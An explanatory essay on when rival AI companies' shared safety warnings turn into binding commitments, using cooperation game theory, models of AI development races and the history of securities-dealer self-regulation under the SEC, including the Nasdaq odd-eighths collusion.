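# When rival AI companies' shared warnings become binding safety commitments, and when they stay talk

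## What counts as a binding commitment between rival firms

Rival companies whose business can do serious harm sometimes promise together to limit that harm. American securities brokers did so in the 1930s, nuclear plant operators after the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and chemical makers after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. AI companies have made similar promises since 2018. Some of these promises became binding, in that a firm that broke one lost something it could not do without, while others changed little.

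AI is a puzzling case because the rivals openly agree about the danger. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories, and notes that no leader of Meta had signed. The New York Times, in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories and pointed out that the industry's leaders were warning about technology they were building. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as signatories.

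The companies kept racing despite their shared warnings. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counts four of them as the biggest AI laboratories: OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Musk's SpaceX, whose AI arm, formerly xAI, makes Grok. All four build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, describes a smaller leading group, in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google dominated the frontier until recently, with Meta and SpaceX well behind.

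Rival AI companies compete for customers and capital. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, by Pejic's figures. Anthropic also raised $107 billion from its stock market debut and a private placement. This money buys computing power. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, revenue pays for more computing power, and computing power produces better AI. It puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. The companies compete for staff too. Amodei asks new hires to tell the companies they rejected why they chose Anthropic, as Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers,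 capital and staff at the same time.

Experts who spoke to the Associated Press in September 2026 thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were also using their warnings to win public favour and set the terms of their own oversight, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). They may well be right, but motive matters less here than it seems to, because a chief executive who signs a statement is free to change course the next day, whether they sincerely fear extinction or want friendly rules.

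### Warnings, promises and agreements

Four different things go by the name of "commitment" in this area, and only some of them commit anybody.

A shared warning is a joint statement that a danger exists. The signatories of the 2023 extinction statement, for example, said what the world should treat as a priority but promised nothing about their own conduct. Economists call such statements cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages that may affect the listener's beliefs". They think such talk can still be useful. If two colleagues want to eat together and one names a restaurant, the other can safely believe it, because the speaker gains nothing by lying and, once believed, has good reason to turn up. Farrell and Rabin call this kind of message self-committing. A rival's promise to hold back usually lacks that property,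 since each firm may do better by pressing on whatever the others do.

Parallel promises are promises that several firms make separately, to the public or to a government, on the same subject. The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 are an example. Each company was responsible only for its own commitments and had no obligation to its competitors. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor whether the companies carried out their commitments.

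In a mutual commitment, rivals promise something to one another. In March 2025, every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies, signed a single agreement on sharing information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. This is a weak example because the Forum's *Progress Update* calls the agreement voluntary and says it "enables" firms to share, and the original announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, mentions no penalty for a member that does not share.

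An enforceable agreement adds a way to detect and penalise breaches. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes how American nuclear operators have one through their membership of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body backed by a federal regulator and closely tied to the operators' mutual insurer. The Institute is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry runs or funds and that writes rules for its members, checks whether they comply and can punish those that don't.

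A commitment is binding if others can detect a breach and the firm responsible then faces a penalty it cannot simply refuse. Rivals can make promises to each other without being bound by them, as the Forum's members seem to have done, and a firm can bind itself tightly to a government while promising its competitors nothing. Parallel, mutual and enforceable promises are therefore not successive stages of commitment. Mutual promises still matter because a firm deciding whether to hold back wants to know whether its rivals will too.

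### How a voluntary promise can bind

A promise can be both voluntary and binding, as a mortgage is. It is voluntary if a firm is free not to make it, and binding if the firm cannot break it later without serious consequences. Accounts of AI policy often blur this distinction by using "voluntary" to mean "unenforceable".

Law textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges, along with the right to sue. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained why a firm might want this right. Nobody will lend to or sign a contract with a company that can't be sued. Being open to a lawsuit lets the company make promises that others will rely on. The right looks like a burden once someone sues, but without it the company couldn't have made the deal.

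A data-protection scheme shows how this works among competing companies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's 2023 *EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework Principles* let American companies receive personal data from Europe if they publicly declared that they would follow a set of privacy rules. Joining is "entirely voluntary", but for companies that join, "effective compliance is compulsory". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, can pursue a company that breaks its declaration, because the broken declaration counts as a deceptive business practice. The Department removes persistent offenders from its list of participants, and they must then return or delete the data they received. A company that leaves voluntarily but keeps the data must continue to protect them, either by following the same rules and reaffirming that commitment every year, or by another authorised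 method.

That scheme works mainly for two reasons. Companies want to join because membership gives them a reliable legal route for European data. And once a company makes the public declaration, an existing agency can use a legal power it already has, so no new punishment was needed. But the companies promise nothing to each other. If a rival breaks its declaration, a listed company can complain only as any citizen can.

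### Six questions to put to any promise

Whether a promise binds is a matter of degree. Almost no treaty has a police force to enforce it, yet some treaties plainly constrain governments more than others. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) score an arrangement on three scales: obligation (whether the parties are legally bound), precision (how clearly the rules define the conduct they require) and delegation (how far third parties have authority to interpret and apply them). An arrangement can score high on one scale and low on another. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, for example, is legally binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to any third party. The Sherman Act, America's main competition statute, is vague, yet courts apply it forcefully.

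Competing firms raise two further problems, exit and outsiders. That gives six questions, which apply as well to a stockbrokers' association as to an AI company:

1. Does the promise name an observable act or threshold?
2. Who checks, and with what access?
3. What happens to a firm that breaks it, and who decides?
4. How cheaply can a firm leave the promise or rewrite it?
5. Does it cover the rivals who could undercut it?
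6. Does a government or a court stand behind it?

This section starts with observable acts because nobody can enforce a promise to be careful. Schelling noted that parties often have to frame a bargain around something they can see, even if they care about something else. For example, an employer pays a salesman for sales because effort is invisible. He added that when a promise can be kept to different degrees, the parties may need an arbitrary line between keeping it and breaking it. In AI safety, a rule that a company must run a named test before it releases a model is enforceable, but a model can pass the test and still be dangerous. A vaguer promise may be closer to the real aim but bind nobody. In September 2026 the leaders of the four biggest laboratories endorsed pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. Berkowitz immediately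 remarked that they had yet to agree on what "slow" meant.

Schemes vary widely in how much access they give a checker. A checker may see only what a company chooses to publish, or may be an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside the company. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Amodei proposed embedded evaluators for AI in September 2026, with offices, access badges and company laptops. Who pays the checker and who may read the findings also matter.

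The main difficulty with punishment is who decides on it. Schelling observed that when a penalty leaves room for judgement, both sides want to avoid the unpleasantness of imposing it. An industry body has this problem when it faces its largest member. AI companies' voluntary commitments had a deeper problem, at least in the spring of 2026. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) concluded that under those commitments no institution could compel a frontier laboratory to change, delay or withdraw a product.

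The fourth question is whether a company can revise its commitments unilaterally. The same work, which covers companies' published plans for which model capabilities trigger which safeguards (their safety frameworks), found that companies did so. Sometimes a promise includes an escape clause, which lets the firm relax it in stated circumstances, such as when a rival does not match it. A firm may want such a clause in good faith, because it is willing to sign only if it can stop when others cheat. A clause with a narrow trigger that outsiders can verify may also bind better than a flat promise nobody believes. An escape clause becomes a problem when the firm alone judges whether the trigger has occurred.

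Industry schemes in AI look weakest on coverage. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that a self-regulatory body can bind its members but cannot reach a company that stays out, or someone who downloads an openly available model and modifies it. One capable free rider, a firm that benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself, can be enough to make everyone else's restraint look foolish. Amodei conceded a version of this when he wrote, as Berkowitz reported, that companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects.

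The last question is whether there is a government backstop, meaning a public authority that can approve, override or replace the industry's own enforcement. The lack of one is a bad sign but not conclusive. Abbott and colleagues deliberately avoided defining law by the presence of a coercive sovereign, because several kinds of international rules flourish without one. They also kept how legalised a rule is separate from whether anyone obeys it, so that researchers could test whether legalisation affects compliance. The six questions likewise describe how a promise is designed, so a promise that does well on all of them can still fail.

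### Where the force comes from

The cost of breaking a promise has to come from somewhere. There are six usual sources, and each of them fails under particular conditions.

The most direct way for rivals to bind themselves is a contract, which lets them sue one another for breaking it, provided a court will enforce it. Schelling's example of an agreement that the law may refuse to enforce is one between competitors about prices. The same branch of law, antitrust, could also apply to an agreement between AI companies to slow down.

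Expulsion hurts a firm only as much as membership helped it. Firms removed from the data-privacy list, for example, lose a legal route for data. Expulsion is a weak threat when a club offers little beyond a logo. Such a club also invites adverse selection, in which weak entry rules attract the firms that most need its good name. Insurance can make membership much more valuable. If an insurer charges more, or refuses cover, when a firm falls short of the industry's standard, the firm faces a penalty before any accident happens. This works only if the firm needs the cover and the insurer can judge the risk.

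Schelling argued that many agreements hold only because each side expects future dealings to be worth more than the gain from cheating once. Reputation can enforce an agreement this way only if a breach is visible and the people who see it care. In some industries, companies also share a reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that frontier AI companies share the risk of a rare, heavily publicised disaster, because an accident at one would damage the standing of all. This gives each company a reason to watch the others, but not to spend more on its own safety than the minimum it can get away with.

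Regulation lets an agency fine a firm or take away its licence, and the prospect of regulation can be enough to make firms follow their industry's own rules. Liability lets people who were hurt sue for damages, whether or not they were party to any promise, but it depends on the wrongdoer being able to pay. Schelling mentions a contractor with no assets, whose promise is weak because a lawsuit against him would recover nothing. An AI company worth a trillion dollars is better able to pay for most accidents, but nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit after human extinction, the risk its chief executive warned about in May 2023.

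## Why shared fear of disaster does not by itself hold rivals to a promise

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose between developing their next model carefully and rushing it. If both are careful, each earns 3. If only one rushes, it takes most of the market and earns 5, while the careful company earns 0. If both rush, they cut corners, split the market and earn 1 each. In the table, A's earnings come first in each pair.

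| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A rushes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Company A earns more by rushing, whatever B does. It earns 5 instead of 3 if B is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if B rushes. B faces the same payoffs, so both rush and earn 1, although each would earn 3 if both were careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If the companies promise each other to be careful, the payoffs in the table don't change. If A believes B, A can earn 5 by breaking its own promise, and if A doubts B, A still does better by rushing. Farrell and Rabin conclude that talking cannot get players to cooperate in such a game. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) tested this with students in Barcelona. One player in each pair sent the other a written message saying which move they intended, and then both chose. Senders promised to cooperate 79% of the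 time and kept about one in ten of those promises.

### What changes when the rivals meet again

Companies that compete for years have more to lose by cheating. Suppose the game repeats with no fixed end and both companies start out careful. If one rushes, the other has probability q of noticing in each round and stays careful until it notices. After that, both rush forever, a threat game theorists call a grim trigger.

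Let δ be the weight a company puts on the future, so that a profit of 1 in the next round is worth δ to it now. Call the lone rusher's earnings T (here 5), each company's earnings from joint care R (3) and from joint rushing P (1). Rushing for one round gains T − R at once. With probability q the rival notices, and the cheat then loses R − P in every later round, which is worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today. Care lasts if the expected loss at least matches the gain, which rearranges to:

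δ ≥ (T − R) / ((T − R) + q(R − P))

The same condition applies to a company that plans to cheat in every round until its rival notices, because it faces the same choice each time.

If the rival always notices cheating (q = 1), the required weight is 2/(2 + 2), or 0.5, so a company will keep its promise if it values next round's profit at least half as much as this round's. If the rival notices only a quarter of the time, the required weight rises to 2/(2 + 0.5), or 0.8. A company also gives next round's profit less weight if there may be no next round. Suppose it would otherwise value that profit 0.95 times as much as this round's, but sees a 20% chance that somebody will have won the race by then. Its effective weight is 0.76, so it will cheat if its rival notices only a quarter of the time.

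A fine can hold a company to its promise even if the company cares nothing about the future. A company that rushes for one round against a careful rival gains 2. If one breach in four is detected, a fine of 8 costs the company 2 on average, which cancels the gain. The fine also works when the rival is already rushing, because rushing then gains only 1, whereas the grim trigger has no further punishment to add.

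A larger prize makes the promise harder to keep. In a winner-takes-most market, a company that rushes alone might earn 15 instead of 5. The weight companies must place on the future then rises to 0.86 if rushing is always detected and 0.96 if it is detected a quarter of the time, and the fine has to rise from 8 to 48. AI may be such a market, because revenue buys computing power, which helps bring in more revenue.

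### When both companies fear the same disaster

So far the game leaves out the danger that the companies warn about. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, is a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing raises the risk of catastrophe and makes opponents more likely to race too. We can add this danger to the game by subtracting a disaster penalty of 3 from each company's payoff whenever either rushes.

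| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **A rushes** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

If one company takes care, the other now does best by taking care too, since it earns 3 instead of 2. But if one rushes, the other still does best by rushing, since it loses 2 instead of 3. Both outcomes are stable because neither company gains by changing course alone. This game is called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only rabbits alone.

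Making the disaster worse does not remove the bad outcome. Any disaster cost above 2 makes joint care stable. Yet no cost, however large, makes care the better reply to a rival that is certain to rush, because the careful company suffers the disaster as well. What greater fear does is lower the amount of trust that care requires. With a disaster cost of 3, A should be careful if it thinks B at least 50% likely to be careful. With a cost of 11, 10% is enough. (All this assumes that one rusher does the full damage. If a second rusher added more than 1 to the disaster cost, A would do better to hold back even against a rushing B.)

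The companies also have to agree about the danger. If A puts the loss from disaster at only 1, it expects to earn 4 by rushing against a careful rival and 3 by being careful, so it faces the prisoner's dilemma again. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which the better outcome similarly depends on the level of risk. Two players who are always unsafe score higher than two who are always safe, 68 points each against 59, until each player's own risk of losing everything passes about 13%.

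Talk is more likely to work in the stag hunt. If A says it will be careful and B believes it, A has good reason to follow through. But in 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann identified a problem. A company that plans to rush also wants its rival to believe it will be careful, since it earns 2 if B is careful and loses 2 if B rushes. Honest and dishonest companies would therefore say the same thing, so B learns nothing from hearing it. Farrell and Rabin took this argument seriously but suspected that talk would still do "a good deal" to help.

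The experimental results are mixed. When Charness's students played a stag hunt with messages, both players reached the better outcome in 86% of rounds, compared with 13% to 21% without messages. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found support for Aumann. By Charness's account, their players announced the cooperative move 81% of the time but made it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% when nobody could talk. When Charness had some senders choose their move before writing the message, coordination became much less reliable and behaviour came closer to Aumann's prediction. An AI company that orders its chips and schedules its next model before endorsing restraint looks more like those senders than the ones who wrote their message first. Unlike the students, AI companies also don't know exactly what they would gain or lose from each outcome.

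Aumann's problem remains even when rivals interact repeatedly. Farrell and Rabin imagine two firms that could raise their profits by limiting output. One proposes that each firm limit its output for as long as the other does. If one firm keeps to the deal, the other's best response can be to keep to it too. But a firm that plans to cheat would make the same proposal, because it would gain from one more round of its rival's restraint. The proposal is more believable if the punishment for cheating leaves the cheater much worse off than having no deal would.

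A warning, unlike a promise, reports what a company believes. Farrell and Rabin describe a relevant 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which a speaker knows some quantity and wants the listener to believe it is a little higher than it is. Precise claims fail because the listener discounts them and the speaker exaggerates further to compensate. Vague claims can still be credible. If the only choices are "low" and "high", a speaker whose quantity is near the bottom may not want to say "high" because it exaggerates too much. The wider the gap between the speaker's and listener's interests, the vaguer the talk has to be, until it carries no information.

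On this reasoning, rivals might learn something when a company says AI is very dangerous, but little when it says a particular model carries a 2% risk. The reasoning assumes one speaker and one listener who knows how much the speaker wants to exaggerate. But AI companies speak to rivals, investors, recruits and regulators at once, and these listeners can only guess whether a company is overstating or understating the risk.

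### Signals that an insincere company won't copy

Cheap talk fails when honest and dishonest speakers find it equally easy. The economist Michael Spence studied the alternative, a costly signal, which is an action that reveals something about the people who take it because others would not find it worthwhile. In the standard example, which Farrell and Rabin mention, an able worker gets more education than a less able worker would be willing to get.

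The two tables show how much A would have to give up to send such a signal. Suppose B will be careful only if it is convinced that A will be. A is either sincere, and counts the disaster loss of 3, or unconcerned, and ignores it. Convincing B is worth 5 to a sincere A, because both companies move from rushing (−2) to care (3). It is worth 4 to an unconcerned A, which then rushes and earns 5 instead of 1. If A visibly gives up 4.5, B can infer that A is sincere, because an unconcerned A would lose more than it gained. But this leaves a sincere A with a net gain of only 0.5.

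A deposit is cheaper. Company A gives an outsider slightly more than 8 and forfeits it if caught rushing. A careful company loses nothing, as long as the checker makes no false accusations. An unconcerned company could also put down the deposit, but with a one-in-four chance of being caught, it would no longer gain by rushing. B therefore doesn't need to know whether A is careful or unconcerned. However, a deposit requires a checker and someone willing to keep the money.

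AI companies could show rivals they are serious by making a sacrifice, such as delaying a model or letting outsiders inspect their work. But when a company delays a model, rivals may not be able to tell whether it gave up revenue or needed the extra months anyway.

### More rivals, and progress they can't see

Trust becomes harder as more companies are involved. Suppose a company benefits from being careful only if every rival is careful too, and it needs to be at least 50% sure that they all will be. With one rival, a 75% chance that it will be careful is enough. With three rivals that each have an independent 75% chance of being careful, the chance that all three are is 42%, so a company that trusts each rival individually may still rush.

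In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, name five factors that would help AI companies escape this trap. The factors match parts of the worked game. Cooperation is easier when companies gain a lot if all are careful, gain little by cheating, lose little if a rival cheats, and would all be badly hurt if everyone rushed. It is also easier when they trust one another to cooperate.

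Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage to moving first, and mostly treat companies as seeking only profit, a simplification they consider pessimistic. They acknowledge that the first-mover advantage may not exist, since latecomers can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes. They also think the AI race may never end, which would help a promise last because rivals would always have another chance to punish a company that broke it. But they note earlier work suggesting that endless races tend to produce a monopoly, which would leave no rivals to punish the remaining company.

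*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI that only one team can win. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A number e, for enmity, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

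If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, the team's safety level times the enmity between teams. But the cut also adds risk in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. These effects balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety (s = 1) if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams each choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. With two teams, halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster from 50% to zero.

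Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous if the two teams in the example can see each other's capabilities. The chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. This may not be a good reason to keep AI companies from inspecting one another, because the teams in the model choose a safety level once and can't respond to what others do, while AI companies release model after model and adjust to their rivals.

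*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival firms that respond to each other. Each firm chooses a development speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability at rate α and fall with its rival's capability at rate β.

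The outcome depends on the disaster rate that racing creates. Only racing is stable below (1 − g)(α − β), only lasting joint restraint is stable above (1 − g)α, and both are stable in between. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a disaster rate of 0.9, both firms would prefer joint restraint, but a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns slightly less (0.340 per unit of initial profit) than if it had raced from the start (0.345). This middle range is again a stag hunt. At higher disaster rates, fear can end the race without any promise. In this model only the leader's capability creates danger, so a leader that pauses reduces the risk even if its rival keeps racing.

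Hidden progress matters most in the middle range. Fudenberg and Koh assume that others discover a firm's internal models only after a delay, during which a firm that cheats can build a lead that later punishment will not remove. Joint restraint then survives only if the delay is short enough, and they suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten it. This argument for transparency, which *Racing to the Precipice* lacks, depends on firms having a bargain to enforce. Even then, transparency may not help at every stage, since *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that verification slows a winner-takes-most race during development but makes its endgame less stable.

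In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two firms agree on how fast safety research is moving and how dangerous it is to outrun it. Real AI companies have no shared measure of either. There are also more than two of them, so under a grim trigger, where any cheating permanently ends cooperation, one cheat or one false alarm could lead all of them to abandon their commitments.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several laboratories that each count only their own share of the danger they create but enjoy the full benefit of arriving early. In the main scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A rule that binds all three stretches this to 69 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If one laboratory adopts the slower pace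 alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also sets the strength of competition so that the laboratories race at the assumed speed, so the model can't prove that competition drives real ones. The model is more useful for showing how a company can fear catastrophe and still race, because most of the loss it would cause falls on others.

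### The threat of a law and the value of a club

Fear of regulation can also restrain an industry. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue that because consumers find it costly to push for a law, firms can head one off by restraining themselves just enough that the campaign no longer seems worth the trouble. As evidence, they report that firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, grew.

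A law that would burden the whole industry works much like the shared disaster. If one company's recklessness would lead to regulation of all of them, each may have reason to stay careful as long as the others do, but a company that expects the others to be reckless still gains nothing by being careful. A law that punishes only the reckless company works like the fine and is a much stronger deterrent.

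A voluntary scheme can also weaken the threat of regulation that produced it. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* describes experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, most of all when every company in the industry joined. The public can measure toxic releases to see what it gained by holding off on regulation, but it has no comparable measure of how careful an AI company is.

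*Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) treats a voluntary scheme as a club whose main benefit is a good name that only members can use. To protect that name, the club needs demanding standards and "swords", meaning outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions that stop members from shirking. Such clubs sometimes work. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash's study of about 3,700 American facilities, found that joining ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, improved the facilities' compliance with government rules.

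Outsiders also have to trust that the club won't quietly weaken its standards after earning its reputation, and firms have to trust that it won't tighten them once leaving has become difficult. Potoski and Prakash suggest giving outsiders a say in the rules or requiring large majorities to change them.

The theory assumes that somebody will reward good behaviour, but even people who care about the environment may leave others to pay for it. AI safety probably has the same problem. A business that buys the more capable model gets all of the extra capability, while most of the extra risk falls on everyone else. The size of the club is also a problem. If every company joins, membership does little to distinguish the responsible ones, so it adds less to each member's reputation. But a promise to slow down works only if every company that could undercut it joins. Reputation alone is therefore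 unlikely to hold a club of frontier AI companies together.

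## Securities brokers: self-regulation under a government agency, 1934 to today

In 1912, investment houses from across the United States formed the Investment Bankers' Association of America to raise standards in their trade. The association had little to offer but its good name. It had no power to enforce its standards, and many members preferred it that way, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*. This effort eventually led to what is now the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which can put a broker out of business. AI companies have taken FINRA as the model for a standards authority of their own.

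### How the dealers got a law behind their rules

The stock market crash of 1929 and the Depression persuaded some leading dealers that they needed legal backing. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 provided it by letting industries write codes of fair competition that had the force of law. The association helped draft one for dealers who traded "over the counter", meaning directly with customers and each other instead of on a stock exchange. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The FINRA Donation*, about 2,200 dealers approved the plan and 44 objected. Officials working under the code tried to stop dealers from undercutting one another with discounts, which may help explain why so many approved it. The Supreme Court struck down the Act in May 1935, which ended the codes.

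By then the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 had created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and put the stock exchanges, which already disciplined their own members, under its supervision. Over-the-counter dealers had no equivalent body. They wanted their legal backing restored, and the SEC wanted their help because, as one of its officials admitted, it lacked detailed information about how they traded. The two sides bargained for months over a bill that became law in June 1938 as the Maloney Act. It allowed dealers to form a national association that would write rules and discipline members under the SEC's supervision.

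Smaller firms feared that "large Eastern houses" would run the new body and considered setting up regional bodies instead. William O. Douglas, the SEC's chairman, told the organisers to build from the bottom up, and the SEC insisted on fresh elections for officers. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered with the SEC in August 1939 and had 2,616 member firms by the end of the year.

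### Why dealers couldn't ignore the rules

The Maloney Act did not require anyone to join the NASD, but it made staying out expensive. Members could deal with each other at wholesale prices, while non-members had to pay retail. If a bond cost $97 wholesale and $100 retail, a member could earn $3 by selling it to a customer and an outsider would earn nothing. The SEC Historical Society calls this privilege "government-sanctioned cartelization". (Competitors who agree among themselves to deny outsiders a discount may break antitrust law, but the law exempts some conduct by exchanges that the SEC supervises.)

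Most dealers joined the NASD, though in 1962 roughly 1,000 of the 5,785 registered with the SEC still had not. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983. After that, a firm that the NASD expelled could no longer work as a broker, whereas previously it had only lost its discounts.

The NASD could also censure, fine or suspend a member, and it could inspect members' books for breaches. Its checks were limited at first. Unpaid officers and committee members ran the organisation, and by 1947 it had enough staff to examine only a third of members' main offices each year. An SEC study in 1963 found that the NASD still relied too heavily on committees and lacked professional managers. It appointed its first paid president the following year.

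The SEC backed these penalties. Under the U.S. Code's *Registered securities associations*, the SEC can register an association only if it finds that the association can make its members comply. The SEC also approves the association's rules, can rewrite them, and hears appeals from firms the association punishes. Those firms can then appeal to a federal court.

Douglas compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun, kept behind the door, that it hoped never to use. The SEC did use its powers, to restrain the NASD as well as to support it. In 1942 the NASD tried to drive out less reputable firms by requiring members to hold a minimum level of capital. The SEC disallowed the rule because Congress had meant the association to be open to the whole industry. In 1945 the SEC decided that the NASD had no authority to enforce agreements on minimum prices.

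The NASD failed badly even though, by the 1990s, it had a good answer to all six questions that help show whether a promise binds. Some of its rules were very easy to check, such as one requiring dealers to report each trade within 90 seconds.

### The missing eighths

The failure was at Nasdaq, the stock market that the NASD had launched in 1971 and both owned and policed. Dealers called market makers each posted a price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it, usually in steps of an eighth of a dollar. The gap between the highest buying price and the lowest selling price, called the inside spread, is a cost to investors. With a spread of $0.25, a customer who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose $250. If one dealer improved its price by an eighth, the loss would fall to $125.

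Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks and found that in 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted odd eighths of a dollar, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. This kept the spread in those stocks at $0.25 or more. Competition should have led dealers to use every eighth, and trading activity and the other usual influences on spreads did not explain why they avoided the odd ones. Christie and Schultz therefore raised the possibility that the dealers were tacitly colluding.

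Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. On 27 May, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using odd eighths, and the average spread in those stocks fell by nearly half. Apple's dealers followed on the next trading day. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994), in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that virtually all the dealers in Apple and Microsoft switched together. It seems unlikely that an innocent change in trading costs happened to coincide with the news reports.

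The economist Paul Godek disagreed, arguing in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* that the cause was how brokers directed their orders. Many brokers sent orders to a favoured dealer, which matched the best price on display. A dealer that improved its price would therefore win few extra orders and earn less on the ones it already had. This explains well why dealers might not bother to compete on price, but it explains less well why they would punish a rival who did.

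The SEC found evidence of such punishment when its staff reviewed thousands of hours of recordings from traders' telephone lines. Its *Report Regarding the NASD and the NASDAQ Market* (1996) describes how dealers who narrowed the spread received complaining calls from other dealers, some of whom refused to trade with them. One trader recalled that such calls had swayed him as a junior because "I wanted to be accepted". The same dealers used odd and even eighths almost equally on Instinet, a private trading system where quotes were anonymous and did not affect the prices that the public paid. The Justice Department found no evidence of an express agreement among all the dealers. The SEC's findings were consistent with that, but the SEC thought the practice harmed investors whether or not there was such an agreement.

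The dealers, in effect, kept a promise among rivals without any law to enforce it. Each dealer's quotes appeared on screen under its name, so the others could spot a breach at once, and the offender had to trade with them again the next day. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) argue that these visible names may have made retaliation possible. They predicted that dealers would use the finer price steps more often when they could quote anonymously, and found this in their data.

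The NASD had known about the practice for years. In June 1990 its trading committee discussed the "ethic" against narrowing spreads and the telephone calls that followed a breach, but decided that this was a matter for a traders' association. In 1992 a senior NASD executive described the peer pressure in a memo and recommended protecting dealers who competed on price, but the NASD did not investigate. After Christie and Schultz's findings came out, the NASD publicly denied the findings and sponsored research to discredit them.

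Market makers held most of the seats on the important committees, and the NASD enforced its rules unevenly. At least 3.6% of Nasdaq trades between February and December 1994 were reported late, compared with 0.09% on the New York Stock Exchange. Yet the NASD delayed or restricted membership for firms that planned to use an automated small-order system that market makers disliked. The NASD's power to exclude firms made its rules enforceable, but it also let dominant members hinder their competitors.

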